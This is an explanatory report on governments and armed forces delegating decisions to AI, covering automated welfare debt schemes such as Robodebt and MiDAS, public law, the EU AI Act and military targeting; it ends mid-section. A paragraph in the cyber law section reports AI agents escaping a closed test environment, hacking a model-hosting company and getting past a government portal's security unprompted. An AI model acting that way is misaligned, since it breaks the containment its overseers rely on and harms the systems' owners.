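# Delegating Government and Military Decisions to AI and Humanoid Robots: Risks, Accountability and Cyber Law

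## What does it mean to delegate a government or military decision to AI?

A government office or an armed force delegates a decision to an AI system when it lets the system determine what happens. The decision may be as small as which tax return an inspector opens first or as serious as whether to fire a missile. States have always delegated decisions to clerks, officers and written formulas, and much of that is harmless. Newer software can also take over parts of a decision that used to need a person's judgement, such as reading a file, weighing conflicting reports or choosing a course of action. Armies want this software so they can find and strike targets faster and more accurately, according to Digital Journal's *'Killer robots' talks in battle against the clock* (2026). Civil offices mostly want to handle more cases with fewer staff.

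### The technologies

A *large language model* is an AI model that engineers train on huge amounts of text and then train to follow instructions. It can summarise a case file, draft a letter, reason through a problem or choose among options that a user describes. Its output is text, which has no effect until somebody acts on it.

In an *AI agent*, a program uses software tools to carry out each step that an AI model writes out, such as a search, a payment or a change to a database. The program then returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next step, until the task is finished. Governance Now's *Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes chatbots, which answer questions, from agents, which can book, pay, record and delete, often with no human checking each step.

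An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), explains how such weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors pick up heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and the weapon applies force when the readings fit a general "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. Landmines work this way, crudely, and so do some of the guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The person who activates such a weapon therefore cannot know in advance exactly what it will strike, or when, or where.

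A *humanoid robot* has a roughly human shape, which lets it use stairs, doors, vehicles, tools and weapons made for people. The shape doesn't determine who or what makes its decisions, which could be a person with a remote control, a computer inside the robot or a model in a distant data centre. People remotely operate most of today's humanoids, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson's briefing *Humanoid robots and the law*. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* says of military machines in general that the same type of software can advise a person on targets or control a weapon directly, and that a robot that uses AI only to navigate or keep watch is not an autonomous weapon. A humanoid with a rifle may therefore leave the decision to shoot entirely to its operator, while a targeting program on an office computer has taken over most of that decision.

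### Four degrees of delegation

An AI system can take over part or all of a decision. It may *inform*, gathering and ordering facts from which a person draws the conclusion. It may *recommend* an action, which is taken only if a person approves. It may *act unless stopped*, while a person watches and can halt it. Or it may *act alone*.

| Degree | Stopping a family's benefit payments | Striking a vehicle |
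|---|---|---|
| Informs | The software shows a caseworker that the father's declared income differs from his employer's figures. The caseworker rings the family, finds out why and decides. | The software marks a truck on drone video and lists where it has been. An officer works out what the truck is and whether to attack it. |
| Recommends | The software labels the case "probable fraud, stop payment". The caseworker confirms or rejects. | The software rates the truck a likely ammunition carrier and proposes a strike. The officer approves or refuses. |
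| Acts unless stopped | The software schedules the stop for Friday. The money ends then unless a caseworker steps in. | The weapon picks out the truck and attacks it unless the operator cancels within a few seconds. |
| Acts alone | The software stops the money and sends the letter. No official looks at the case unless the family appeals. | A drone with no radio link searches an area, matches the truck to its target profile and attacks. |

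The largest step is from recommending to acting unless stopped, because it changes what happens when nobody does anything. If the caseworker is ill on Friday, the family keeps its money under a system that only recommends, but loses it under one that acts unless stopped. The welfare and military cases also differ in how fully a mistake can be repaired. A welfare office can pay the family back, though it cannot undo an eviction in the meantime, while nobody can reverse a strike on a truck that was carrying farm workers.

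Military writers use the word "loop" to describe much the same scale. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the definitions in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A human is *in the loop* when the weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. This includes "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves towards the chosen target. A human is *on the loop* when an operator can monitor and halt the attack. A human is *out of the loop* when the weapon, once active, selects and attacks targets with no further intervention. These correspond to recommending, acting unless stopped and acting alone.

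The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon is broader than "out of the loop" because it also includes weapons that a human supervises. Such disagreements are common. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into them.

Whether a human is in the loop also depends on who defines the loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the term to a 1965 review of AI for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to drop the term, and illustrates the problem with adaptive cruise control, which slows a car automatically when something is ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop is defined as driving the car, because they are steering,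 but the same driver in the same car is only on the loop, watching, if it is defined as keeping a safe distance.

The US Air Force's planned "loyal wingman" raises the same difficulty with more at stake. It is an uncrewed jet that would take directions from the pilot of a crewed one, much as a football team takes a called play. That pilot could be described as in the loop or on the loop, and Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, would count a human who only gives the initial order as out of it. Identifying the specific decision before describing the degree of autonomy avoids this problem, because we can establish who chose a particular truck as a target even when there are several answers to whether the aircraft is autonomous.

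### Formal and practical delegation

DiNapoli also objects that the term "human in the loop" sets no minimum standard for the human's involvement. An officer who approves a proposed strike in five seconds is as much "in the loop" as one who studies it for an hour.

*Formal delegation* happens when a law, regulation or order gives the decision to the system. *Practical delegation* happens when a person still signs but nearly always follows the output. Suppose the caseworker must process two hundred flagged families in a day, sees little besides a risk score, and has to justify in writing every flag they reject but none they confirm. The software then effectively decides whose payments stop, even though it formally only recommends. The ICRC warned in June 2026 that users of military decision-support systems, which rank, recommend or draft options for a human who formally decides, may rubber-stamp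 the output in this way, especially when time is short. It attributed this risk to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

But a high rate of agreement does not prove practical delegation. If the software is right 98 times in 100, a careful official will also agree with it about 98 times. A better test is how often the official catches the two errors. Measuring that requires someone to establish independently which answers were wrong.

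Formal delegation can leave people with a good deal of control. A crew that switches on its ship's missile defence delegates each decision to fire, but the crew has chosen where and when the system operates and what kinds of object it may fire at, and a sailor can cancel a shot. US policy rests on a similar idea. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means people must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it manually.

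Human influence can shrink or grow early in the targeting process. Mitt Regan, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that debate has focused too narrowly on the final moments of an attack, when people and decision-support tools have already interacted through several stages of choosing the target (article abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War*, 2026). Software may already have determined which of a thousand trucks an officer sees before the officer approves a strike on one of them.

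### The case for delegation

Some decisions must be made faster than people can make them, and the standard example is how to stop a missile closing on a ship. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told senators in 2020 that the armed forces had to move towards humans on the loop to decide "at the speed of relevance", while keeping the key ethical decisions for people. An autonomous weapon could also keep working where the enemy has cut its communications, and it may spare a soldier from going there.

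Human decision-makers also have weaknesses. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe how drone pilots far from the battlefield still suffer fatigue, distress and mental overload, which slow their reactions and lead to errors. Software has none of these problems and can perform consistently around the clock. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Showing that the technology does this in practice, and not only that it can, would require casualty figures from comparable attacks.

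The ICRC, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, accepts that careful use of decision-support systems could help an army learn where civilians are and choose the means of attack least likely to harm them. But it adds that these systems could not make an unlawful targeting policy lawful, and would only let the army apply that policy faster and more widely.

The argument over delegating welfare decisions to software is about cost and fairness. Two caseworkers may decide the same case differently because one is tired or dislikes foreign surnames. A program with fixed rules gives the same file the same answer every time (a large language model may not), and each extra case costs very little. But the program also repeats its flaws consistently. A rule prejudiced against certain families can harm all of them across the country, whereas a prejudiced caseworker harms only those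 whose files they handle. Software trained on past decisions may also have learned the prejudice in them.

### Three claims to test separately

Critics of delegation often run together three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

**Authority is moving to machines.** Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, recounts how a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. These were probably the first deaths of their kind. In 2024 the Pentagon's AI chief, Craig Martell, said that keeping a human in the loop for every autonomous decision was probably no longer possible. But the ICRC finds that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and that a human operator supervises almost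 all of these weapons. A White House framework of 2024 also barred US agencies from using AI to remove the human from decisions critical to launching nuclear weapons. A few deaths in Ukraine cannot show how far authority has moved. Measuring that would require counting decisions and recording how much of each is delegated and how often a person changes the outcome.

**Machine decisions can fail in ways that are large, fast or hard to reverse.** On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's automated early warning system falsely indicated an American nuclear attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov sensed a false alarm and disobeyed orders. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Law and National Security*, his decision stopped what could have become a catastrophic retaliation. Petrov's doubts would have made no difference if the system had been able to retaliate on its own instead of only reporting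 an attack. However, this one case does not show that people generally make better decisions than machines. A fair test compares the system's failures with those of the people who would otherwise do the same job. Machine failures may follow a different pattern, because one fault can repeat across thousands of decisions before anyone notices.

**Existing law does not assign responsibility for these decisions.** Governance Now observes that when an AI agent does damage, the vendor can say the customer used it outside its intended scope, the customer can say it trusted a product it had paid for, and the engineer can say nobody trained the model to do that. All of them may be right, and the victim still bears the loss. Lawyers and philosophers call this a responsibility gap: a harm for which no person meets the ordinary conditions of blame or liability. Courts can close some of these gaps with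 existing law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, for example, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for a refund policy that its chatbot had made up.

Opinion divides more sharply about war. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international law governs human decisions and fails to capture what autonomous weapons do. The ICRC told the United Nations in 2025 that the humans who use a system must comply with the law and remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful. These views are closer than they seem, because a commander can be legally responsible for a strike even though a prosecutor may be unable to prove that the commander intended or foresaw it.

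### Why cyber lawyers have taken up the question

*Cyber law* is the law on computers, networks and data, including rules on computer crime, security duties, electronic transactions and the cyber operations of states. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, keeps a *Global Cyberlaw Tracker* that follows legislation in 195 countries on electronic transactions, consumer protection, data protection, cybercrime and indirect taxation. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether cyber law is a separate field. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook mocked the idea as a "law of the horse", arguing that general rules already cover people who sell horses or get kicked by them, so no special subject is needed.

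None of those five headings mentions weapons or welfare decisions. But software that makes a decision for a state tends to carry it out by logging in to systems, moving money and copying personal data, all of which are familiar to cyber lawyers. AI agents have also begun to do things that would look like crimes if a person did them. Governance Now cites OpenAI agents that escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another agent that got past the security of an Australian government health data portal. Nobody had told the agents to break in, which is a problem for criminal law because guilt usually depends on what a person intended.

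Cyber law also bears on military decisions. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, so its requirement for human judgement does not cover an AI agent that attacks a power grid's computers. States have also spent years working out norms for their conduct in cyberspace. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, examines what negotiators on military AI could learn from those efforts.

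The cyber lawyer Pavan Duggal is a prominent advocate of the campaign in India. He wants strict AI rules to protect national security and human rights, as Chundawat (2026) reported in *India Urged to Establish Agentic AI Laws to Safeguard Sovereignty*. His firm helped to organise a conference on AI agents and cybercrime in New Delhi in November 2026, where a retired air marshal, Ajay Kumar Arora, told Governance Now that the government controls its ammunition but has no control over AI tools. That is an overstatement for software that a ministry buys for its own offices, because the state can write both the contract and the law. It is closer to the truth for models that foreign companies build, run and update from abroad.

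## Which government decisions are already made by software, and what has gone wrong?

Tax and welfare offices delegated decisions to software long before language models existed. Programs work out tax bills, set benefit rates, issue speeding fines and select which claims inspectors examine. Most attract little attention because they apply clear rules to correct figures. The best-documented failures come from Australia, the US state of Michigan and the Netherlands, and in all three the government was trying to recover money from people who had claimed benefits.

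These systems were very different from current AI. Australia's did arithmetic, Michigan's followed fixed rules, and the Dutch one was a statistical model trained on past cases. But judges and public inquiries have spent years establishing what happened, which they have not done for most newer systems.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated debt recovery process known as Robodebt. The department took a person's income from tax office records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period, and compared the result with what the person had declared while claiming benefits. If the averaged figure was higher, the program flagged a possible overpayment.

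Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the next 13 fortnights and correctly declares no earnings. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaging divides this by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. To calculate the resulting debt, assume a simplified version of the real rules in which the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150.

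| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | not relevant | A$175 |
| Supposed overpayment | none | A$425 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

Averaging is accurate only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and those people rarely claim unemployment benefits. The method therefore tended to fail for the people the department applied it to, such as casual workers and students with summer jobs. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the scheme, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in a preface published in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

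After flagging a discrepancy, the department asked the person to explain it. The debt stood unless they sent enough information, so it was up to the alleged debtor to stop the system, sometimes with payslips from years before. The department looked for overpayments as far back as 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking regulator. The department could then take the money from future benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her account in 2017 without warning, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

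Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful claims at A$1.763 billion or more against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, or roughly A$2,000 each. The harm spread widely because the program repeated its mistake in every file where earnings were uneven and nobody supplied better evidence. It also worked much faster than caseworkers had, raising the department's income checks from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

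Appeals didn't solve the problem, because when a tribunal cancels one person's debt, the same rule still applies to everyone else. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous decisions, Beach noted, and the government also had legal advice that the method was unlawful. The department did not appeal against the rulings it lost, so no higher court had to decide whether the method was lawful until victims began to sue in 2019.

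The government stopped raising debts on averaging alone that November and reduced all the averaged debts to zero in 2020, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a verdict the government repeated in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Victims received about A$112 million in a 2021 settlement. In June 2026 Beach approved another A$475 million, partly for misfeasance in public office, the civil wrong of knowingly or recklessly abusing official power. People who developed a psychiatric illness after a victim's death can claim a share. Payments should start before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

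Officials' dishonesty also helped Robodebt survive. Australia's anti-corruption commission, the NACC (2026), found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. According to independent MP Kate Chaney's statement *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), one misled another department while a cabinet submission was being prepared in 2015, and the other misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, and referred nobody for criminal charges. Robodebt's arithmetic was simple enough to check with a pocket calculator, so the scheme lasted four years more because of the people running it than because of the difficulty of the software.

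### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The program compared what claimants had declared with what their employers had reported. Where the two differed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking after finding work. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the program issued a finding of fraud. In some cases it also spread an employer's quarterly earnings figure evenly over the weeks, the same mistake as Robodebt's but on a smaller scale.

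Fraud normally requires intent, and failing to answer a questionnaire is very weak evidence of it. Even so, the penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest, and the agency could seize wages and tax refunds to collect it.

Later reviews found that Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system made 40,195 findings of fraud with no human involvement between October 2013 and August 2015, and that about 85 per cent were wrong, Robert Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018). Staff had some part in another 22,589 findings, of which 44 per cent were wrong. The comparison is rough because staff may have handled different kinds of case. Even if their involvement did halve the error rate, almost half of the findings they had a part in were still wrong.

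Michigan stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015 and refunded about US$21 million. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that victims could seek damages for violations of their constitutional right to due process. The state then agreed to pay another US$20 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Software played a smaller part in the Dutch case. The tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether the parents qualified. From 2013 it used a model trained on past applications to give each new one a risk score. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications but could not see why the scores were high. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship.

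After that, people caused most of the harm. The tax authority read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit if they had broken any condition, so a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could leave them owing tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Officials also labelled parents fraudsters on weak evidence and refused them affordable repayment plans. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and many lost homes, jobs or marriages. A parliamentary inquiry reported an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

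It is hard to establish how much the model added to the harm. Officials had been pursuing whole groups of parents without it, such as everyone who used a particular childcare agency, and the repayment rule would have been just as harsh on any family they checked. The model directed more of those checks at people without Dutch citizenship. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality data.

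A model can still be unfair when it leaves out nationality. Amsterdam later built a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications for investigation, using 15 characteristics and excluding nationality, gender and age. A 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* reported that the first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch nationals. The city's engineers reweighted the training data and the bias disappeared in tests, but in a live pilot the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city dropped it.

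### What carries over to current AI

A current language model would probably not make Robodebt's mistake. It could be used to work out from a few payslips and a bank statement that the woman's earnings stopped in December. An AI agent could also write to her employer to confirm this. Human staff used to make roughly the same check, but the department dropped it when it automated the process.

Apart from the calculation itself, Australia and Michigan both treated a failure to reply as proof, put the burden of proof on the people with the fewest records, and started collecting money before hearing their side. A government that followed the same procedure with the best AI model could still take money from people who had moved house and never saw the letter.

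Errors may also become harder to prove. A lawyer could quickly explain income averaging to a judge and show that it was wrong for a whole class of people, because the same calculation was used for every victim. A language model may treat two nearly identical files differently because of small differences in wording, and its stated reasons may not match the process that produced its answer. Each fault might then harm fewer people, but they would find it harder to prove. A single error could still affect many people if, for example, many offices buy the same model and it classifies clumsy writing by non-native speakers as evasive.

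### Where automation has improved decisions

Michigan also has one of the better examples of helpful automation. State law lets people clear certain old convictions from their record, but for years they had to apply. In *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (2020), J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found that only 6.5 per cent of eligible people had their convictions cleared within five years. In April 2023 the state began to clear eligible records automatically, and officials expected about a million people to benefit. Similarly, since 2019 Estonia has offered parents family benefits when the population register records a birth, without waiting for them to apply.

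These programs are about as simple as Robodebt. They work better partly because they use the facts that matter under the law, such as the date and type of a conviction, while Robodebt estimated fortnightly income from annual income. Most of their mistakes also do less harm. A person whose conviction the program misses is no worse off than before and can still apply.

Some evidence also supports statistical prediction. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that releasing defendants in order of predicted risk could cut crime by people awaiting trial by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 42 per cent without more crime. These estimates came from a simulation, and real judges may ignore or misuse such a model. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher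 Mills ran a randomised trial in US child protection, where teams decided which reports of possible abuse to investigate. When the teams could see a risk score, hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by roughly 30 per cent. The teams still made the decisions, so the trial supports giving officials a prediction but is little evidence for or against replacing them with one.

### Albania's AI minister

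In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI "minister" called Diella and promised that it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Diella had begun that January as a chatbot on the government's services portal. It appears as a woman in traditional Albanian dress.

Legally, Diella is not a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, and that Diella was not on the list of 16 whom the president approved. Article 2 of a presidential decree instead made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. The president's office described this as a specific function of the prime minister, according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*. Periskopi's *Berisha sends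 “Dielle” to Constitutional* reported that the opposition Democratic Party called the decree a serious violation of the constitution and said it would go to the Constitutional Court. If Diella ever chose the winner of a tender, the decree makes it fairly clear that Rama would have to answer for it in parliament.

In October 2025 DW found no evidence that Diella had a real role in any decision. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT specialist, called it "just a chatbot". Rama's plans are more modest than Diella's title suggests. In remarks published by the Albanian Government, he said that corruption enters tenders through terms of reference written to suit one bidder, and recalled a tunnel contract that required experience with musical systems. He said Diella would make such favouritism impossible and that the documents companies submit would become public. Software could plausibly help with both.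 Language models are good at tasks like spotting absurd requirements, and publishing documents does not require AI.

More than a year later, most of this had yet to happen. In August 2026 the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, described AI in procurement as a goal for the following autumn in an undated notice, MIA's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. Around October 2026 she was promising a start that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. On 17 November the avatar presented a new model of centralised state purchasing, according to Kalemi's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). At the same event Rama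 announced a second avatar, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* quotes Rama as looking forward to the two avatars having much more control of the process and losing bidders being able to check the paperwork page by page.

Prosecutors investigating AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella, accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, IntelliNews reports. The agency's director and deputy director face charges, though prosecutors had not indicted anyone by August. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted the irony on the avatar's first anniversary. Whoever maintains a program that screens tenders can also change what it looks for, so preventing corruption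 still depends on honest maintainers, or at least on outsiders who can inspect their changes. An actor, Anila Bisha, has separately sued the government for using her face and voice without permission, which the government denies.

### AI-assisted lawmaking

On 14 April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to write new laws and revise existing ones, according to Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025). A new Regulatory Intelligence Office in the Cabinet's secretariat runs the project, according to the government site UAE Legislation. The office is to build a single map of federal and local laws, linked to court rulings and government procedures. Software would track each law's effects on the economy and society and recommend changes. The government expects the project to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 per cent, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet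 approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem*, but this forecast doesn't measure the quality of the laws.

A later white paper describes a system that finds gaps and conflicts between laws and drafts new text for review "within parameters set by humans", in the words of the law firm Pinsent Masons. Formally, the AI would only recommend laws, and people would enact them. But drafters have considerable influence, because later debate tends to start from their wording and a busy cabinet will not reopen every clause. The same system would also propose a law and then supply the measurements ministers use to judge whether it worked, which would be a weakness even if human staff did both jobs.

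ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini model draft safety regulations, and that the department's chief lawyer had told staff the rules needed only to be good enough. American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before it takes effect, which gives outsiders a chance to catch errors. Staff may catch errors before publication if they carefully read the drafts, which Gemini can produce in minutes.

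### Language models in national administrations

Some of the clearest evidence of language models affecting real decisions comes from unannounced tools. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, wanted to cancel contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. A DOGE engineer wrote a script that asked a language model which contracts were "munchable", meaning the department could do without them. ProPublica obtained the code and described it in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025). The script gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each document. The model also made up contract values, listing more than a thousand contracts at US$34 million each when some were worth as little as US$35,000.

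The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Department officials said staff reviewed the list before cancelling anything. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts. Staff may have wanted to end some of them anyway, so this isn't proof that the tool caused the cancellations. To judge whether it did, a reader would need to know how many flags the reviewers rejected and how much time they had.

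Another case came to light through a lawsuit over the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds museums, research and documentaries. *The New York Times* reported in March 2026 that DOGE staff had given ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked it to say, in under 120 characters, whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The agency had cancelled more than 1,400 grants in April 2025. A yes or no with a few words of explanation is a very weak basis for ending somebody's funding, though people decided what to ask ChatGPT and why.

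Since January 2026, private companies have used AI in six US states to help judge whether Medicare, the public insurance for older people, should cover certain treatments. Only a licensed clinician can refuse coverage. But the companies earn a share of the spending they avert, so they have an incentive to refuse more often, whatever the software recommends.

Other uses are closer to clerical work. In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult on about 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The tool sorted the responses into themes, and its results closely matched those of officials who sorted them by hand. In January 2026 the government announced a pilot for which it had chosen the AI company Anthropic to help build an agent that would guide jobseekers through government services. This is a much more limited task than deciding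 who receives benefits.

A grand title is therefore a poor guide to how much a system decides. Diella is famous, but there is no documented case of it awarding a contract. A little-known script written in a hurry helped choose which services for veterans might end.

### What public law demands

Public law in most democracies sets similar conditions for a decision that harms somebody. An official or body must have the legal power to make it. The person affected must be able to put their case and learn the reasons, and a court must be able to review the decision.

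Software can make it unclear whether an official has made a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax officer entered details into a computer template, which generated a letter that appeared to waive interest on a taxpayer's debt if he paid a lump sum by a certain date. He paid, and the tax office then demanded the interest. The Federal Court ruled for the office by two judges to one. The majority held that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, warning that this approach did not suit a time when machines increasingly produce government decisions. On the majority's reasoning, an agency could disown an automated promise that a citizen had relied on.

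Parliaments can pass laws that let the responsible official use computer programs to make decisions and that treat the results as the official's own. Australia's social security legislation already does this. Robodebt was unlawful anyway, because no law allowed the department to base a debt on averaged income alone.

A hearing and reasons do little to help people if nobody will explain the software. The Dutch government used System Risk Indication (SyRI) to pool records on work, tax, housing, benefits and debts and identify people who might be committing fraud. It ran the system in poorer neighbourhoods and kept the risk model secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and the government did not appeal. The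 judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but they couldn't verify how this model worked or whether it discriminated, and the people it flagged had no good way to find out or object.

Wisconsin's Supreme Court had reached a different result in a case involving similar secrecy, *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. Its maker would not reveal how the program weighed its inputs. The court upheld the sentence because the score had not been decisive and the judge had given independent reasons. It also required future reports to warn that the method was secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies had found worse treatment of minority offenders. These warnings alert judges to possible errors but don't help them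 find one in the case before them. The Dutch court also had to decide whether a whole surveillance scheme was justified, whereas the Wisconsin court had to decide whether one man had received a fair sentence.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization could try to avoid this rule by having a person sign off on each decision, but the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and the agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore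 cover some cases where the formal decision-maker relies heavily on software. In February 2025 the court added, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An agency can give such an account for a table of points, but it is still unclear what would count as one for a language model's reading of a file.

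Article 22 of the GDPR gives governments broad freedom to use fully automated decisions, as long as national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. German administrative law, for example, permits them if a statute authorises them and the decision involves no discretion, which suits a tax assessment better than a judgement about whether a parent acted honestly.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, cancel or reclaim essential benefits, as well as many uses in policing, migration and the courts. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. The public authority must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and power, and must assess the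 effect on fundamental rights before first using the system. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision, and experiments on human reviewers give reason to doubt that these oversight powers are enough.

The Act's definition of AI leaves out programs that only follow rules written entirely by people, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt or much of MiDAS. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A claimant who loses a benefit because of a high-risk system before 2 December 2027 must rely mainly on Article 22 and their country's administrative law.

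## Which military decisions does AI already make or shape?

AI software now helps with almost every stage of an American air strike, including choosing what to bomb, and journalists have described similar systems in Israel. People still formally approve the strikes in both countries. In Ukraine, a few drones appear to have chosen their own targets. The EU's AI Act does not apply to purely military systems, so its rules on human oversight do not cover the armed forces' targeting software.

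### From finding a target to assessing the damage

Suppose US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, is looking for an enemy missile launcher hidden beside a warehouse. Based on accounts from the Ukrainian news site Hvylya and the trade publication Defense One (2026), it would handle the search roughly as follows.

Someone first has to find the launcher, but drones and satellites record far more than people can watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of images from one company's satellites. AI models scan the images instead and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a launcher.

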